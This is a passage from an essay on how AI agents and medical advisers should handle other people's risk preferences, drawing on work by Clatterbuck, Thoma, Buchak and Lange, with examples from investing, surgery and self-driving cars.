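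Some patients will not give a usable number. Van Osch and colleagues excluded one respondent who objected to gambles over years of life, saying, "God decides what will happen, not I." An assistant advising such a patient cannot exclude them as an experiment can. It should record the answer as a refusal to trade risks in this way, rather than treat it as missing data and fill in an average.

The case for correcting a patient's answer is especially weak when their words and actions agree. If someone says they want a 90% chance and then turns down a real operation with a 75% chance, the corrected preference contradicts both what they said and what they did. A correction is more useful when words and actions conflict, because it may explain the conflict. Past choices may predict the patient's next decision better than instructions do, as they did in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but they do not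 show whether that decision is a mistake.

### Patients who have lived with the illness

The participants in van Osch and colleagues' study were healthy and had to imagine having arthritis. People who live with a long-term illness or disability often rate it as less bad than healthy people expect. A patient's answer can therefore change in the few years after diagnosis, even if the illness does not.

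Suppose a patient says 90% at diagnosis and 95% three years later. In the table of corrections, these become 0.65 and 0.76. A system using the corrected figures would recommend the 75% operation at diagnosis and advise against it three years later. Without the correction, it would advise against the operation both times.

Attention explains part of the difference. Infante and colleagues cite research in which people judging their satisfaction with life gave extra weight to whatever they were thinking about. A healthy person asked about arthritis thinks about painful joints, not the meals, friends and work that would carry on much as before. Present feelings also affect choices about the future. In another experiment they describe, office workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Similarly, a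 patient's fear on the day of diagnosis may affect how they judge the next thirty years.

If a patient's later answer is higher because they have learned what the illness is like, it is better informed and deserves more weight. But the patient may also have lowered their expectations or forgotten how full health felt. Or they may now care about different things, in which case the earlier answer accurately reflected their values at the time. An assistant can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right, but it can ask the patient what changed.

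A decision about one patient's own treatment should follow the answer that patient gives now, after hearing how people with the illness usually feel later on. This information corrects a belief without changing the patient's risk preference. If the operation will still be possible next year, the patient can also wait and see how they adapt, which matters a great deal when the operation might kill them. If it works only in the first few weeks, they have to rely on other patients' experience. Decisions about a public budget raise a separate question, because taxpayers who have never had the illness bear the cost. Using patients' ratings for these decisions can also disadvantage patients, because the better they adapt, the less a cure appears to be worth.

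### Patients who cannot answer

An unconscious patient is the hardest case for any objection to correcting patients' answers. Infante and colleagues illustrate the 2001 proposal with a doctor who must choose a treatment for such a patient now and has the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. Nobody can show the patient the inconsistency, and a doctor who refuses to choose between the answers is still making a choice.

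Some researchers have suggested that AI models could use patients' records, their writing or the choices of similar people to predict what such patients would want. If developers test a model against what patients say when they are awake, it will score well by predicting 90% for a patient who would say 90%, even if that answer is distorted. If developers correct the answers first, the model will learn to recommend the 75% operation, and its accuracy score will depend on the correction as much as on the patient. Developers can check predictions of uncorrected answers by asking patients who are awake, but they have no independent way to check predictions of corrected answers.

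A doctor or an AI system can at least check whether the dispute affects the decision. The face-value answer of 90% and every corrected version support going ahead with an operation that has a 95% chance of success and refusing one that has a 60% chance. The decision depends on the theory only when the chance is between 65% and 90%, and in that range the system should tell the family and the doctors that the patient's own answer was no.

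## A proposal: should an AI agent copy its user's risk preference?

Even after an agent has learned its user's risk preference and corrected any mistakes, it still has to decide whether to act on that preference. People who act for others differ on this. A personal assistant books flights the way the boss likes to travel, while a doctor does not order every possible test just because a patient is anxious. Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote their 2024 report, which OpenAI funded, to help developers decide whether an AI agent should be more like the assistant or the doctor.

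### Representatives and tools

Some agents are representatives, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call proxies. A representative, such as an assistant that answers email and arranges meetings, acts in the user's name, and other people treat its actions as the user's own. If it makes promises the user would consider reckless, it misrepresents the user, even if the promises work out. A representative should therefore copy its user's risk preference as closely as it can.

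Other agents are ready-made tools meant to get a good result. The developer either decides how much risk a tool takes or offers several versions and publishes how each has performed. American workplace pension plans already offer employees a similar choice among a few portfolios designed by experts. An AI travel agent could come in several versions, from very cautious to risk neutral, with figures for how many flights each version's users missed and how long they waited at airports.

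Clatterbuck and colleagues describe seven arrangements, listed here from the least developer control to the most.

| Arrangement | What an investment agent might do |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | Invest as it predicts the user would |
| Deference with limits | The same, but refuse to put everything into lottery tickets |
| Adjustable default | Start risk neutral and move part of the way towards the user's preference |
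| Group default | Use the typical preference of people like the user |
| Menu | Let the user pick a cautious, moderate or bold version |
| Fixed by domain | Take one level of risk with pensions and another with small purchases |
| Fixed everywhere | Take the same level of risk for every user and task |

They lean towards tools, partly because data on people's risk preferences are too coarse to support a close copy, and partly because developers share responsibility for what their agents do. These reasons support different conclusions. Coarse data are a reason to offer only a few broad levels of risk, but the developer can still defer to the user's choice among them. Only shared responsibility gives the developer a reason to overrule that choice.

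### Which evidence to trust

An agent can imitate the user's recorded behaviour, follow what the user says about themselves, or learn from the user's choices between hypothetical options. Clatterbuck and colleagues trust hypothetical choices least, because people choose differently when the money is real and because the results depend on the method. They also advise against building any one theory of choice into an agent, whether expected utility, Buchak's theory or prospect theory. Different theories fit different people, and probably the same person at different times.

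They have more confidence in a simple question about risk in general. They cite Dohmen and colleagues, who surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that answers to such a question predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. Answers about separate areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and using the answer to place them in one of five classes.

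| Answer | Class | Arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely risk averse | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | More risk averse than average | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average (the default) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | More risk seeking than average | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extremely risk seeking | 1 hour |

The agent then adjusts to the user within each domain. If a user in the second class keeps booking tight connections, the agent takes more risk with their travel but not with their investments. If the user's behaviour differs greatly from their answer, the agent moves them to another class.

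Broad classes make an agent less likely to mistake noise for a precise preference, but they do not remove the noise. Bagaïni and colleagues found a reliability of 0.61 for self-descriptions. At that reliability, if someone answers 7 and the average is 5, the best estimate for that person is about 6.2, which belongs in the default class. An agent that used the raw answer would book this person's taxi an hour later than one that used the estimate. Clatterbuck and colleagues call for more research on the classes, which they have not tested on users.

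Clatterbuck and colleagues also recommend using past behaviour from the domain where the agent will act, and the general question matters most when no such behaviour has been recorded. Their advice therefore need not conflict with Ellis and Huang's finding that past choices were a better guide than written instructions.

They also suggest that after a bad result the agent should tell the user how likely that result was, say 20%, and ask whether they still want it to make similar decisions. The answer would reveal more about risk preference than a satisfaction rating, which mostly reflects luck. The timing is a problem, though, if people exaggerate their caution just after a loss, as Capponi and colleagues assume in their model of robo-advice.

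### Three positions on taking risks for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out the possible answers to the underlying moral question. Thoma describes a patient choosing between two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral person takes the second treatment and a cautious person may prefer the first, even if each values every year of life equally. Thoma considers both choices reasonable.

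Now suppose the patient is cautious and someone else has to choose. On the *permissive* view, the chooser may apply any reasonable risk preference, including their own, so either treatment is acceptable. On the *required* view, one standard applies whatever the patient or the chooser prefers. If the standard is risk neutrality, the chooser must pick the second treatment. On the *deferential* view, the chooser must follow the patient's preference and pick the first.

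Supporters of deference argue that a person's risk preference helps determine which gambles are in their interest, or that respect for autonomy requires following it. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* summarises an argument by Makins that starts from current medical practice. If doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad each outcome is, they should also defer to them about risk, and so take more risks with patients who want them.

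The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that the chooser should have more freedom, because they will feel responsible if things go badly and may reasonably refuse to let that happen "on my watch". Thoma replies that if the choice of risk preference belongs to the chooser, it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the patient but not bolder. Bovens's argument is also hard to apply to an AI agent, since it depends on how the chooser would feel. Developers could make a similar argument, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers' risk preferences should count because developers may be liable for harm. But a developer's fear of a lawsuit does not show that caution is better for the user.

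How people choose for others does not settle whether an AI agent should copy its user's risk preference. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu in which people's choices for others had little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose. They were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less.

### The reckless adviser who was lucky

Thoma argues that the answer depends on what a risk preference is. It may be only a strategy for getting money, health or whatever else the person wants. Or the person may also care about the risk itself, for example because they hate living with uncertainty.

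Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet that could lose all of a cautious client's retirement savings. The bet pays off and leaves the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If the client was cautious only as a strategy for having enough money, they have lost nothing they value, but if they also cared about not being exposed to such a risk, they have lost something despite the profit.

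Even if caution is only a means, the adviser did not serve the client well. When the adviser made the bet, it exposed the client to a serious chance of ruin for a small gain, and an adviser who repeats such bets will eventually ruin someone. The client can object to that without valuing safety for its own sake. The case shows only that, if risk preferences are means, an agent may use a different strategy from the user's, provided that strategy is reasonable.

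If people value low risk in itself, Thoma thinks the usual reasons for deferring to their values extend to their risk preferences. If caution is only a means to their goals, an agent can serve those goals without it, and it is also less clear that respecting their autonomy requires the agent to be cautious. For example, if someone always takes the left-hand of two identical lettuces, handing them the right-hand one doesn't wrong them. A risk preference may matter more than a habit like this if it is part of the person's character, but even then a cautious person may be happy for someone bolder to act for them.

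An agent should therefore ask users how much risk they want *it* to take, as well as how much they take themselves. A user who is nervous about investing may want an agent to take more risk than they would, and copying their caution would go against their wishes. If the user wants the agent to be as cautious as they are, the agent has a reason to comply even if their caution is only a means to some other goal.

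### When the agent does not know

An agent cannot defer to a user's risk preference if that preference is unknown. For such cases, Buchak proposes choosing as the most cautious reasonable person would. In one of Buchak's examples, an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, which may be due to a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice is safe but helps only a little. You may take the gamble with your own shoulder, but you should give your acquaintance ice, because you do not know whether they would accept the risk. People could reasonably blame you for choosing heat, but not for choosing ice.

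Clatterbuck and colleagues quote another example, in which a carpool driver finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing the belts, but not to arrive late because of the repair.

Caution looks right in both examples partly because it has little downside, but with retirement savings it can cost a great deal. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for three model portfolios over more than four decades, starting in 1970.

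| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value of $10,000 | Largest loss along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

The conservative saver would have finished with less than half as much as the aggressive one. A saver given the conservative portfolio by default could therefore have a serious complaint, although these figures come from one period in which stocks did well, and the aggressive portfolio may not always do better. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that losing future income matters in the same way as losing money one already has, and that treating the loss of existing money as worse already assumes a strong form of risk aversion.

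However, Buchak's rule does not always choose the safest option, because it gives worse outcomes more weight but still gives some weight to better ones. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak presents it as an alternative to the Precautionary Principle that takes account of what precautions cost.

Suppose a safe fund will leave a saver with €200,000 at retirement, while a stock fund will leave either €150,000 or €400,000, with equal chances. For simplicity, assume each euro is worth the same to the saver. If the most cautious reasonable person treats the half chance of the larger amount as a quarter, the stock fund is worth 150,000 + 0.25 × 250,000 = €212,500 to them, and the default should be stocks. If they treat it as an eighth, the stock fund is worth €181,250, and the default should be the safe fund. Savers whose preferences are unknown would then each give up €75,000 on average.

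The result changes at a weight of one fifth. Buchak excludes extreme caution as unreasonable, but a developer would still have to decide where reasonable caution ends, and in this example that decision determines everybody's pension.

Even the safe fund may leave the saver without enough to retire on. If they need €300,000 for a minimally decent retirement, the safe fund is certain to fall short, while the stock fund gives them an even chance of reaching that amount. Thoma describes an argument by Hecht that a chooser may take risks for someone else when the gamble could lift that person above such a threshold. Short-term caution can also conflict with long-term caution, since a person who dislikes bad years in the market may fear poverty in old age even more.

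Thoma notes that Buchak did not at first explain why being too bold with someone else's outcomes is worse than being too cautious. Buchak later argued that choosing for another person is like dividing benefits among that person's possible future selves, so the worst-off self has a special claim. But the worst-off self's claim would seem just as strong when the person's risk preference is known, and then Buchak defers to that preference. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) developed the comparison into a single framework for both cases.

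An AI agent often needs the default only until the user answers a question. The default matters more when the agent cannot ask, or when one setting must serve many people. If the user has time to answer before an irreversible decision, the agent should generally ask rather than rely on what a hypothetical cautious person would want.

### One bet and ten thousand

A developer makes the same choice for many users at once, which can change what level of risk is reasonable. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an agent should take the point of view of the individual user or of someone who controls many agents, such as a designer or regulator.

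A cautious person can reasonably refuse an even chance of winning 120 or losing 100, although the average gain is 10. Suppose a developer's agents face many such bets with independent results.

| Number of independent bets | Average total gain | Chance of a total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 38% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | Less than one in a billion billion |

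Refusing all 10,000 would be hard to defend if the developer cared only about the total.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. In a single emergency, many people would save the one, and Thoma does not think that is irrational or immoral. Over 100 independent emergencies, the cautious policy saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Someone setting the policy for all 100 should therefore be risk neutral in each. Developers usually program agents to maximise an average score, which builds in the designer's point of view without anyone having argued for it.

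In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) objected to similar reasoning from a colleague who refused a single bet but offered to take 100 of them. Samuelson replied that if losing $100 hurts, losing $10,000 must hurt too, and 100 bets make that loss possible. Thoma accepts that expected utility theory has trouble allowing one person to hold both preferences. But here a user refuses the single bet and a developer accepts the whole series, so neither is inconsistent.

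A more serious difficulty is that the total may not belong to anyone. If 10,000 users each take one bet, about 5,000 lose 100, and the winners' gains do not help them. The developer sees an almost certain profit across all the bets, but no user receives that total. A risk-neutral setting would suit these users only if the service pooled the results and paid each user about 10. It would also suit a single user whose agent makes thousands of small independent bets, because that user receives the total.

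The argument is stronger when each person either lives or dies. With only two possible outcomes, everyone who wants to live prefers the lower chance of dying, however cautious they are. People who do not know which accident they will be in would therefore all choose the policy that saves more lives on average.

### When the bets are not independent

The calculation also fails if the bets tend to win and lose together. For n bets, each with standard deviation σ, the variance of the total is

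nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two bets. Here σ is 110. The table gives the results for 10,000 bets, treating the total as roughly bell-shaped except in the last row, where all the bets win or lose together.

| Correlation between bets | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | Less than one in a billion billion |
| 0.001 | 36,500 | 0.3% |
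| 0.01 | 110,500 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 348,000 | 39% |
| 1 | 1,100,000 | 50% |

The average gain is 100,000 in every row. But with a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 bets are about as risky as 100 independent ones, and adding more bets hardly helps.

AI agents' results are likely to be correlated because many agents run the same model on similar information. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs, and warn that a few models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If 10,000 investment agents all buy the same shares, their developer has made one very large bet, so the case for risk neutrality no longer holds.

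A shared error in the estimates has the same effect. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average and changing kills 200. But if the software has underestimated the danger of changing lanes and the true chance is 0.2%, changing kills 400 on average. Because every car makes the same error, repetition does not average it out. A developer who relies on results averaging out over many cases has to be confident that the estimates are accurate as well as that the results are independent.

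### Cars and the people around them

Cars also endanger people who did not choose them. Even the owners may not want a car that copies their driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) found that people preferred a considerably more defensive style than their own. They tended to choose the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. A car that learned from their driving would therefore take more risk than they wanted. Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018), however, found that younger drivers preferred automated driving that resembled their own, while older drivers preferred an unfamiliar style.

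Tesla lets drivers choose a profile for its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Some early profiles allowed the car to roll through stop signs. In early 2022, after talks with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove this behaviour. In October 2025 it introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying the law. That month NHTSA also opened a wider investigation into traffic violations by the software.

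The recall is an example of limited deference. Drivers could still choose between calmer and more assertive driving, but they could no longer choose to break a rule that protects other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that no car should copy a driver who goes 30 miles an hour over the limit or cuts across lanes. They add that a cautious preference can also lead to dangerous driving. If an owner is very averse to being late, a car that acts only on that preference may speed, because speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time.

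A self-driving car should follow its owner's risk preference when the risks fall mainly on the owner, such as when it chooses a faster road that sometimes jams. That preference should count for much less in deciding how closely the car passes a cyclist, who has not agreed to the danger and gains nothing from the time saved.

Letting each owner choose can also leave all the owners worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Gogoll and Müller that everyone may choose a selfish setting for their own car while preferring a world in which all cars had a considerate one. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short article for the London School of Economics, Thoma explains that a regulator can ask which combination of driving styles is safest when the cars interact, but an individual owner has to take the other cars as given.

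Bold settings can put pressure on people who never chose them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, and cautious drivers speed up because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Bold AI agents could similarly drive up prices in a market, and people who want a flat or a concert ticket might then have to take risks they dislike.

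### What developers owe users

A developer who sets an agent's limits takes on some responsibility for what happens within them. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence, which is failing to discover a risk, from recklessness, which is knowing about a risk and doing too little about it. To avoid negligence, developers should test how agents with different risk settings perform and publish the results. To avoid recklessness, they may have to refuse to offer some settings, such as one that would have an investment agent put everything into lottery tickets.

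Asking the user to supervise does not remove this responsibility if the user cannot realistically do so. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in the United States. The system detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying it and alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. Investigators said the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a user's approval should count only if the user has enough time and information to judge what the agent is about to do.

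Some philosophers and lawyers go further and argue that developers have fiduciary duties to users, as American robo-advisers already have to their clients. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes this argument about developers of assistants that people use over long periods. These developers control how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Users cannot inspect its training or check whether it serves them, and they come to depend on it as they share more information.

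These conditions alone do not make a relationship fiduciary, since employers also have power over people who depend on them. According to Lange, the relationship becomes fiduciary because the developer has in effect undertaken to act for the user by designing an assistant to appear attentive to the user's interests and to encourage their trust. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not necessarily cancel that undertaking.

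Developers would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange derives measures from these duties, including limiting optimisation for engagement, monitoring for harm across all users, and telling users about important changes. Loyalty would forbid a developer from making an investment agent take more risk because active trading earns higher fees. Candour would require the developer to tell users when an update changes how much risk the agent takes by default. Such a change could easily go unannounced, since Mikaelson and colleagues found clear differences in risk aversion between current models.

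Lange also argues that a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. That suggests the lucky adviser did wrong by gambling with savings a client had entrusted to them, whether or not the client lost anything they valued. The same would be true of a developer whose agent took such a bet and won.

Whether developers are fiduciaries remains disputed. Lange notes that earlier proposals to treat digital services as fiduciaries have drawn sustained criticism, and the account does not necessarily cover models that people run on their own computers. It also does not settle what a developer should do when users' interests conflict. Developers would owe these duties to users, so the duties do not protect a pedestrian from a car that follows its owner's preferences. To protect third parties, Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on a separate duty to everyone a product affects, which can require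 a developer to refuse a setting that the user wants.
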